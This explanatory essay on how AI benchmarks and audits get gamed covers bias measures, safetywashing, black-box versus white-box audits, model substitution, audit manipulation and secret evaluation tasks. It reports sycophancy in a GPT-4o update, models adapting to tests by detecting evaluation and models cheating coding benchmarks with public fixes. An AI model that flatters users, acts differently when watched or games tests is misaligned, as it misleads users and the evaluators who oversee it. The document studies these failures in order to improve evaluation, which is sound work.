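A, B and C count the model's answers to questions where the groups differ. A counts the times it picks the right group, B the times it picks the wrong one, and C the times it answers that there is no difference. D and E count the times it picks either group in the other half of the questions, where it should treat them alike. Suppose a model gets A = 600, B = 100, C = 300 and D + E = 200. Its DiffAware is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that never distinguishes between groups has a DiffAware of 0, and one that distinguishes between them whether or not it should has a low CtxtAware.

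Of the ten models tested in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o did best on the older bias tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. They rarely exceeded 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Wang, Phan and colleagues also added other researchers' instructions for reducing bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. DiffAware scores fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. This is direct evidence that pushing a model towards what is usually considered an unbiased answer can make it less accurate.

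The objection about answer keys applies to half of this benchmark. Four of its eight sets concern facts or law, but the other four depend on values, for example about affirmative action or who may wear a Lakota war bonnet. A reader who rejects those values can ignore those four sets, and the researchers advise against averaging all eight. The instructions lowered scores most on the value-based sets, but they also lowered scores on most of the factual ones.

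### Flattery

Users' approval is easy to collect and seems a reasonable sign that a chatbot treats people well, but a chatbot trained to win approval may treat them badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after giving approval more weight in its training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

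OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant and click thumbs-up before finding out how the plan turns out.

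According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's tests before the release did not detect the model's flattery. The company had asked its human testers to concentrate on tone and style without mentioning flattery, but some still felt that the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released it anyway because users liked the new version in trials that compared it with the old one. Those trials were a poor check because they measured approval again. The testers' unease was better evidence, although it was not quantified.

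### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers also used people's approval to measure *alignment*, or how well a model does what its users and developers intend. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that this measure and many other safety scores mostly measured a model's capability. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which the paper called *safetywashing*.

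They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put each test on the same scale. They then looked for the single weighted sum of the tests that best captured the differences between models. This technique, principal component analysis, gives each model i a capability score

capabilityᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + wₖBᵢₖ

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's result on test j and wⱼ is the weight of that test. The sum accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

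| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
| BBQ, no answer in the text | Stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
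| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A positive figure means that more capable models got better safety scores. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They noted that ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. But they warned against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability.

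In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics and of bias correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same subject. The main findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Tests of refusal and over-refusal were exceptions, since they had a strong negative correlation with each other and clearly measured something besides capability.

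A shared scoring method, such as multiple choice or an AI judge, was a better predictor of how similarly two benchmarks ranked models than a shared subject was. Two tests of gender bias can therefore disagree more than a test of gender bias and a test of racial bias by the same designers.

Other recent results show that ethical behaviour does not simply follow from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone AI agents are to unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality. Chiu and colleagues found that scores in maths, code and science did not predict how well models reason about moral questions. Both results fit Ren and colleagues' suspicion that the task a model is given in a test makes a large difference.

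The choice of score can change the answer even within one test. Wang, Han and colleagues found that accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. Their results also show that small samples can mislead. With seven models, that share seemed to fall as models got better at avoiding harmful tasks in another benchmark, AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

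### What a high correlation proves

If a safety score correlates at 0.8 with capability, a buyer who already knows how capable a model is learns little from the score. A developer can probably raise the score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. This is a good reason to doubt a company that cites such a score as evidence of its safety work.

ETHICS may still be a valid test even if its scores rise with capability. More capable models may know more about everyday morality, as older children know more than younger ones, and ETHICS may measure that knowledge well. Ren and colleagues accept that a test can track capability and still capture a desirable property, but they advise working on something else in that case, because the property will probably improve anyway. A correlation across models doesn't establish cause, either. The companies with the most capable models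 may also spend the most on safety training, and capability and safety scores would then rise together even if capability did nothing for safety.

A score can even be useful for one comparison and misleading for another. The Brier score measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, and lower is better. If c is the model's confidence in an answer and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence, then

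Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The Brier score combines the error in a model's confidence with a second part that depends on how often the model is right. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so the confidence error is zero for both, but the first model still gets a better score, 0.09 against 0.24. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between the Brier score and accuracy on MMLU, and only 0.20 when they used a measure based on confidence error alone. The Brier score can still show whether a training method has reduced the confidence error of a single model whose accuracy hasn't changed.

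A low correlation with capability doesn't guarantee that a test is good, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. To find out what a test measures, researchers need to compare it with other tests and read its questions. Desai and colleagues did both for BBQ, a bias test. They found that BBQ accuracy ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, probably because a model can give a wrong answer through poor reasoning as well as through prejudice. They also found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score companies report with a new commercial model.

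## Does the opacity of black-box models make gaming easier?

Whether opacity makes gaming easier, as critics of AI often say it does, depends on what is opaque and to whom. The researchers who studied BBQ, for example, could read its questions, but they could only infer from the answers why a model had gone wrong.

A model is opaque when an examiner can't see how it reaches its outputs, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A test is opaque when the people or models taking it don't have access to its questions or scoring rules, as with a benchmark whose questions are hidden. Reporting is opaque when readers see some results but not how many others there were, as when developers tested privately on Chatbot Arena.

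Opacity should make gaming easier when it hides how a model works from its examiner, but harder when it hides how a test works from people trying to game it. A lender's secret formula can have both effects, because it is a test for applicants and a model for the regulator to examine.

Opaque reporting has little to do with how a model works. Even for a simple formula, a bank could compute ten fairness metrics and publish only the best result. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers mostly evaluated their proprietary systems themselves and chose which methods and results to disclose. Developers could end this kind of opacity by publishing every result, without revealing how their models work.

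### What a clean result leaves open

The argument against opaque models is that outsiders who can't see how a model reaches its answers can judge it only by those answers. Many different models would give the same answers to any finite set of questions, and some of those models behave badly on other questions. A good score therefore cannot show which of these models the outsiders are testing.

As Casper and colleagues put it, a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box without further assumptions. With one further assumption, though, queries can show quite a lot. Suppose a model fails on one request in 1,000. If an auditor sends n random requests, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

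(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If a model fails on one request in 1,000, an auditor who sends 1,000 requests has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. With 3,000 requests, the chance drops to 5%, so 3,000 clean answers are good evidence that the model fails less often than that. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail hundreds of times a day. These estimates assume that the auditor's requests are a random sample of the ones users will send.

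If the model fails only under conditions that the auditor never creates, the auditor will miss the failure, however many requests they send.

The best-known precedent is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which the US Environmental Protection Agency learned about in 2015. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls how the company's engineers wrote software that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Repeating the test would have kept producing clean results. The engineers understood the software, so it was a black box only to outsiders. The essay warns that AI developers could do the same, and that models can also adapt to tests without anyone telling them to, which is why testers worry about evaluation awareness.

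*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not started screening its advertisements systematically. Meta could do this because it could see what the regulators were searching for, and it didn't need a complicated model.

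### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Access | What auditors get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to their own queries | Run test sets and try to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Search for failures more efficiently |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study what the model represents internally, and train it further |
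| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace problems to their source and decide what else to test |

Auditors can test a model's abilities more thoroughly if they can train it further. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the ability can remain, and a small amount of extra training can bring it back. An auditor who can only send queries sees the refusals and may conclude that the model lacks the ability.

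White-box access also offers a way around the sampling limit. Suppose an auditor is testing whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but may never ask about the subject where it panders. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to detect the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, that is evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander on any subject. Success would be much weaker evidence of pandering, since a model can encode a user's politics without using them in its answers.

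Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect. Explanations that auditors compute from a model's outputs are not a safe substitute, because someone who wants to hide a harmful decision can make them misleading.

For many problems with benchmarks, the developer's records would help auditors more than the model's weights would. Auditors need the training data to search it for test questions, and a published model's weights don't show how many other versions the developer tested.

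Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, whereas a document may describe the system wrongly. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that auditors need more. But Cen and Alur also say that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which is true only if the system treats the auditor like any other user. The emissions regulators had this kind of access to Volkswagen's cars, and their results did not match how the cars behaved on the road.

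Developers object that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work on the developer's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do, or run their analyses through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

An audit is of little use to customers if they get a different model than the one audited. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one service charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a cheap open model.

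Customers can detect a swap as crude as this one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a program trained to recognise the styles of different models identified the right one about 98% of the time and told larger from smaller models of the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried the method on *quantised* models, which are copies that store their numbers less precisely and so cost less to run, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help either, because its answers typically named its family but gave no reliable information about its size or precision.

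Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each word is a stronger test, but in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not reveal them. A difference that no program can find in the text may not matter to most customers, but Cai and colleagues warn that such changes to a model might affect its safety or introduce biases, and an audit of the original model would not reveal this.

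More sensitive tests for model substitution can flag honest providers. A company that sells a coding agent may turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning or add its own instructions while still running the model it advertises. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried six existing tests on services that honestly ran the model Qwen3.5-27B in nine permitted configurations. Every test wrongly flagged the provider in at least one configuration, and three did so every time reasoning was off. Some permitted changes altered the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a cheaper derivative did.

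Collecting more data can make false accusations more common. When Lu and colleagues compared services only with the default configuration, quadrupling the data raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%. The extra data made it clearer that the services differed from the default, which was true but irrelevant.

Their own method, CertClaim, first records how the model behaves in every permitted configuration. It rejects the provider's claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. In tests with 44 models, it kept false accusations within the set limit. It rated a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99% of the time on average, versus less than 77% for the earlier methods.

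CertClaim needs a trustworthy sample of the real model for comparison. Anyone can download an open model, but for a closed one, Lu and colleagues get the sample from the developer's own service. Their method can therefore catch a dishonest reseller, but not a developer who gives auditors one model and customers another.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to check developers too. The auditor and the developer load the model and the tests into a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer that isolates what runs inside it. The hardware signs the results, and users can then verify that they are using the model that passed. A prototype ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1. The developer has to cooperate, and everyone has to trust the hardware maker. This method would not have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, because the cars ran the same software in the laboratory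 and on the road.

### Hiding a bias from an auditor

A company can also keep the same model and change a few of its answers during an audit. In a fairness audit, very few may be enough. Godinot and colleagues prove that, to pass a test of demographic parity, a provider has to change at least

(actual gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers. Suppose an auditor submits 400 loan applications, 200 from each group, and the gap in approval rates is one percentage point over the limit. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the provider needs to change only two. If the smaller group has just 40 applicants, one change moves its rate by 2.5 points.

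An auditor can plant applications whose real outcome they already know, for example from submitting them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider can't recognise these applications, five of them have about a 2.5% chance of exposing one of the two changes, and 50 have about a 22% chance.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which of its answers the auditor reads. For example, the provider might have to answer 2,000 applications and commit to those answers. The auditor then reads 400 of them using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that conceals which ones were read. In calculations based on three real datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detecting manipulation. The chance remained very small on a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, even with 50 planted queries.

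This protection depends on how cautious the provider is. To remove an excess gap of one point across all 2,000 applications, the provider would have to change ten answers, or 0.5% of the total, the same share as before. It would then pass about half the time, depending on which 400 answers the auditor read. To be nearly certain of passing, it would have to change many more answers, which would make it easier to catch. A provider that accepts even odds of passing is no more likely to be exposed by a planted application than under the ordinary audit, although it will fail the audit itself much more often.

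Auditors who have data with known outcomes can also check whether a platform's answers are too inaccurate to come from a real model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this check fails if the platform knows what the auditor considers plausible, because the platform can then choose answers that look both plausible and fair. The auditor must therefore keep the data private.

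Even when the auditor had private data, a platform in one set of experiments could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger audits, with up to 5,000 queries, prevented this in one of the four cases shown, which was judging whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. Unmanipulated models rarely get this wrong, so altered answers stand out. Predicting whether someone has a job is harder, so altered answers can pass for ordinary mistakes.

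These are worst cases, in which the platform recognises every audit query. They show what a dishonest provider could do undetected, but not how many providers try. A difference between a system's behaviour under audit and in ordinary use also needn't be deliberate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and independent scientists, which drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study.

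### Should a lender hide its rule?

Lenders often argue that secrecy prevents gaming, because applicants who knew the rule would adjust their applications to fit it. Computer scientists call the study of this problem *strategic classification*. Hennessy and Goodhart model the same problem, with applicants who alter the facts that carry the most weight.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think that people who make this argument usually exaggerate the danger. A loan applicant can game a lender's rule only if the rule relies on facts loosely tied to what the lender cares about. The applicant must also be able to change those facts, know roughly how the rule combines them, and gain more from a loan than the changes cost. Canadian banks publish their criteria for assessing mortgage risk, such as income, employment and liquid assets. Cofone and Strandburg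 see no gaming there because these are hard to fake, but they give no figures to support this. An applicant who starts paying bills on time after learning that it counts is also responding to the rule, but has become a better borrower.

Secrecy makes more sense when people can easily avoid the check. Drivers who know where the police are testing for alcohol can take another road. In other cases, Cofone and Strandburg suspect that some organisations talk about gaming because they don't want scrutiny. They also point out that an organisation can safely disclose part of a rule. If a parole board reveals that its software predicts rearrest rather than violent crime, prisoners can't exploit this, but the public can object to it.

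Secrecy can also make the lender's decisions worse. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a true score of at least 50, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 60, everyone with a true score of 50 or more can reach it and nobody else can. If it keeps the cut-off secret, an applicant with a true score of 55 may guess that the cut-off is 58, inflate their score only that far and be turned down.

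Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the *price of opacity*:

price of opacity = error rate with a hidden rule − error rate with a published rule

One study estimated how much hiding a lending rule reduces its accuracy. It used about 20,000 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who guess the rule from decisions about other people. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096.

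Qualified applicants with few contacts suffered most. One simulated applicant would have got a loan by reporting their true details. But nearly all of their contacts had been turned down, so the applicant guessed the lending rule wrongly, changed their details and was refused.

Hiding the rule can also make decisions more accurate, because applicants' wrong guesses sometimes happen to correct the lender's mistakes. The lender in this experiment designed its rule for applicants who knew it, then hid it from them. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender who can predict applicants' guesses can account for them when designing the rule, though few lenders are likely to know what applicants will guess.

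Rules that change over time can cause larger losses. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), applicants don't know the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, much as students might look at a university's earlier cut-offs. In some worst cases, this multiplies the number of mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher if applicants give more weight to old rules. A γ of 0.9 means about ten times as many mistakes. An ordinary lender's losses could be far smaller than in these worst cases.

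*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that a decision-maker may do better by revealing its whole rule than by hiding it, but that revealing only part of the rule is sometimes best. For example, a lender might say that it ignores collateral.

All of this concerns what applicants should know. It gives a lender no reason to hide its rule from an auditor, who can read it under a confidentiality agreement, as financial auditors read company accounts.

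### Models that people can read

An *interpretable* model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a formula that adds up points for a dozen facts about an applicant. An auditor with the formula can read it to find out whether it uses an applicant's postcode, instead of running thousands of queries. The auditor could also see any line of code written to detect audits, but would still have to check that the company really uses this formula.

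Being readable does not protect a metric from Goodhart's law. Britain's M3 measure of the money supply was a simple sum, and it still failed as a policy target. Amsterdam's welfare model was also readable, but its bias reversed in the pilot.

Readable models may even be easier for applicants to game. Cofone and Strandburg argue that complexity deters gaming because an applicant would have to understand how numerous facts interact and change several of them together. If a lender replaces a neural network with a published scorecard, regulators can check the model more easily, but applicants can also see which facts are worth altering.

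Complexity offers much less protection against an algorithm than against people. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n sampling exploited the reward models' errors using only their scores. An AI developer therefore can't count on opacity to protect a grader from automated search.

Requiring models to explain themselves would create another metric if regulators or customers scored the explanations. If people gave high marks to convincing explanations, developers would have a reason to train models to be convincing, whether or not the explanations were accurate. Training on users' approval made GPT-4o more flattering in much the same way. A score based on whether an explanation helps people predict the model's decisions in new cases would be harder to raise without making the explanations more accurate.

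## What keeps a metric useful for longer?

No remedy for Goodhart's law counters all of its causes. For example, new test questions stop a model from reciting old answers, but they don't help measure abilities that the test leaves out.

### More than one metric

A single metric gives people a reason to neglect whatever it omits, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teaching predicts. Manheim (2023) argues in *Building less-flawed metrics* that even a crude extra measure can help. For example, if a school's score also counts the hours its pupils spend on art, the school has less reason to cancel art classes.

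Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several metrics for AI systems too, partly because it is harder to game several at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours and adopted seven criteria instead, including mentoring, integrity and quality of work. They give no figures on whether the lawyers' behavior improved. The experiments on surrogation are firmer evidence. In them, paying managers on several measures made them less likely to mistake a measure for the real goal.

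Adding metrics doesn't help if they all share a weakness. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on every test. Likewise, a model that can look up official fixes on GitHub can cheat on five coding benchmarks as easily as on one. Someone also has to decide which metrics matter, and *Measuring the right thing* argues that reporting every possible fairness metric does not remove the need to justify that choice. A company that publishes 20 metrics can still quote only the favorable ones.

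### Merging them into an index

Buyers and regulators often want one number. In Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue that merging metrics hides the trade-offs between them. Suppose a model scores 70 for both safety and coding, and its successor scores 60 for safety and 90 for coding. The average rises from 70 to 75 even though the successor is less safe. Developers can also use an index like this to see which component is easiest to raise.

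*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats combining rankings from different metrics as a voting problem. Suppose accuracy ranks three models A, B, C, speed ranks them B, C, A, and cost ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no model wins overall. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

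The circle cannot arise if the models can be placed on a single line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the models on either side lower the further they are from it. *Beyond Arrow* looked for this pattern in results on the 57 subjects of MMLU and found that it held for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics (41%). An overall ranking can therefore be reasonable, but evaluators have to check whether the pattern holds for the models and metrics they use.

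Combining groups into one average can reverse a comparison. Suppose 90% of rich pupils and 60% of poor pupils pass an exam in one state, compared with 85% and 50% in another. The first state does better with both groups. But if 80% of its pupils are poor, compared with 20% in the second state, its overall pass rate is only 66%, while the second state's is 78%. Manheim cites real state education rankings in which states change places in this way.

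### Questions nobody has seen

Evaluators can counter contamination and tuning to particular questions by keeping a test private or writing new questions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a coding benchmark that keeps collecting problems from three programming websites, so evaluators can test a model on problems published after its training ended. *Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for engineers, reports that some models score sharply lower on such problems, but it also warns that small sets of new problems give noisy results. A model that would answer 80% of all possible questions correctly could easily score anywhere from 69% to 91% on 50 of them.

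Private tests cost money. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that they also need a trusted third party, limit how often developers can test, and put open-source developers at a disadvantage. Private tests can still leak to developers who run the models on their own servers. All tests, private or public, are also getting more expensive to run. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking frontier models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

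Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Meta's Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made equally many errors on the public maths benchmark GSM8K, but after researchers corrected mistakes in the benchmark, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. Cruz and Aji (2026) report this case in *LLM Olympiad*, where they propose keeping questions secret only until the test is over.

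In their plan, organisers collect tasks and publish a *hash* of the encrypted collection, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered a task. Developers then commit to one version of their model without knowing what types of task to expect. The organisers run every model in the same harness and afterwards release the tasks, the code and the results. Committing to one version prevents developers from picking the luckiest of 27 official scores, and the shared harness prevents them from choosing favourable settings. But each event needs new tasks, because the old ones have been published. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a similar system and concedes that it would be extremely demanding for the people who write the tests.

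### When the developer knows more than the evaluator

Developers who know that a benchmark covers coding and mathematics can neglect everything else, even if they never see the questions. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The developer may have its own private tests and know about abilities or dangers that the evaluator has never thought of.

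The evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and score them. The developer then trains whichever model it expects to score best. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score. What the evaluator really wants is a high value of

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

Here f(θ) is the score of model θ on task f, and μ(f) is how much that task matters to society. The sum covers all tasks, including those the evaluator doesn't know about.

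If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that when the list is incomplete, no fixed scheme can guarantee the best model for society. They prove this by constructing a case in which such a scheme fails, so a published benchmark can still work well if untested abilities improve along with the tested ones.

They propose that the evaluator keep its tasks private and draw one at random. The developer then has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up. Suppose coding and medical advice matter equally, the developer has 100 units of effort to divide between them, and the score on each is ten times the square root of the effort spent on it.

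| What the developer expects | Effort on coding and medicine | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly coding | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 | 50 |
| Coding 80%, medicine 20% | 94 and 6 | 97 and 24 | 61 |
| Coding 50%, medicine 50% | 50 and 50 | 71 and 71 | 71 |

The evaluator need not own a single medical question for this to work, as long as the developer believes it might.

Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

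4B × TV(μ, π)

where π is the developer's expectation and B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight in π that would have to move to match μ. In the table's middle row this share is 0.3. The formula then allows a loss of up to 120 points on a 100-point scale, although the actual loss is about 10. The guarantee therefore means little unless the developer's expectations are already close to what society needs.

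Secrecy also wears off. Each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests, and if medicine never comes up, the developer will stop preparing for it. With k tasks per round, the upper limit on the loss after t rounds grows in proportion to

kt / (kt + N)

where N is the number of tasks in the world. If N is 400 and the evaluator uses four tasks a round, this fraction is 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes each score noisier, since the variance of the score is roughly σ²/k, where σ is the spread of scores across tasks.

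The evaluator therefore has to keep finding out what it has missed, for example from users' reports of failures. In the model, it discovers a neglected area each round and moves a share ρ of its testing there. If ρ is 0.1, the part of the loss limit that comes from the original gaps shrinks to 35% of its starting value after 10 rounds and 12% after 20, though errors in finding the gaps leave some loss behind. Truong and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks to use:

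k = σa / (√a − σ), where a = ρN

With N = 400 and σ = 0.5, this gives about 3.4 tasks a round when ρ is 0.1 and 4.7 when it is 0.2. An evaluator that fixes its gaps faster can afford to reveal more. (The rule counts noise and lost quality as equally costly, which few evaluators would accept without question.)

To test this, the researchers extracted eight underlying skills from 48 AI models' answers to the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They then simulated an evaluator that knew only 90 of 400 tasks, none of which needed more than four of the skills. When the evaluator published its list of tasks, the developer's model fell well short of the best possible one. When the evaluator chose tasks at random, the model came close to the best if the developer knew about nearly all the skills and had enough practice tasks. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator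 never corrected its gaps, but rose and then fell if it did.

The simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the experiment can't show how a real company would respond. Hiding lending rules, after all, often made decisions worse because applicants guessed the rules wrongly. Truong and colleagues assume that training for a task always makes the model better at it. This is more realistic for AI developers than for loan applicants, but it ignores tricks such as disabling a test.

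Their least favourable case is an evaluator that publishes everything and rarely updates it, which they say describes many benchmarks today. Finding new tasks is not the main obstacle, since researchers were producing hundreds a year while HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

### Choosing the criteria afterwards

Manheim advises metric designers to imagine how they would game a metric before anyone's pay depends on it. If they find a weakness they can't fix, they can keep the metric secret, randomise it, or decide part of it after everyone has acted.

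Suppose a regulator announces ten fairness checks and draws three at random at the end of the year. If a company games one check, there is only a 30% chance that the check will count. If it neglects four, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them will be drawn. Announcing the lottery in advance also addresses any suspicion that the regulator picked checks to punish a particular company.

Without such a rule, setting criteria afterwards invites favouritism, and people may think it unfair even when it isn't. It also delays feedback on what a company should have improved. A company that picks its fairness metric after seeing the results is fairness hacking, so Manheim suggests leaving the choice to an uninvolved third party.

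Secret criteria are most useful the first time they are used, because people then work out from the rewards what the evaluator is measuring. Officials whose own performance depends on the results may also have a reason to leak the criteria. Secrecy also fails if people don't understand the goal, because they don't know what to work toward.

Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for getting the highest score, which reduces the pressure to optimise the metric. A salesperson with a fixed target has less reason to harass customers after meeting it. But limits can also become targets. When regulators capped the hours airline crews may work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as possible. Manheim supports these strategies with examples and judgement, not comparative trials, so they are better treated as a checklist than as proven remedies.

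### Asking the people affected

Thomas and Uminsky describe how some English hospitals gamed targets for emergency department waiting times in the 2000s by keeping patients queuing in ambulances, or by putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the hospitals did not control their answers, so the survey was a useful check on the records.

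People who know a field can also notice when a metric measures the wrong thing. Thomas and Uminsky describe a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records. Its best predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which don't cause strokes. The records showed only who had been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who see doctors often.

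Outside auditors can sometimes do this kind of check with little access. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial tools that predict job applicants' personalities, and found their predictions too unstable for the tools to count as valid personality tests. But stability is only a minimum requirement, since a tool that gave every applicant the same personality would be perfectly stable.

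An audit can fail because of what it leaves out. *Making Algorithms Public* (2024) compares four audits and finds that their success depended on how people defined the system and what they counted as success, both of which interested parties can dispute. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* warns that audits that rely on metrics are also subject to Goodhart's law. Consultation has a similar weakness, because a company can hold ten meetings with welfare recipients and change nothing. *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* reports criticism that counting participants can turn public involvement into a token exercise.

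### Watching a system after release

Testing before release can't show how a system will behave once its users change or it no longer detects signs of a test. Monitoring in ordinary use addresses both problems. The EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor high-risk systems on the market and report serious incidents, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of AI medical devices to plan how they will check later changes. But a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped compared with pre-release testing.

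The bank Wells Fargo shows why monitoring should include a measure that staff are not trying to raise. It treated the number of products sold to each customer as a sign of good long-term relationships. Staff were under intense pressure to increase that number, and they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Manheim suggests checking for overzealous selling by tracking repeat sales and customer satisfaction, which should rise with sales if the relationships are real.

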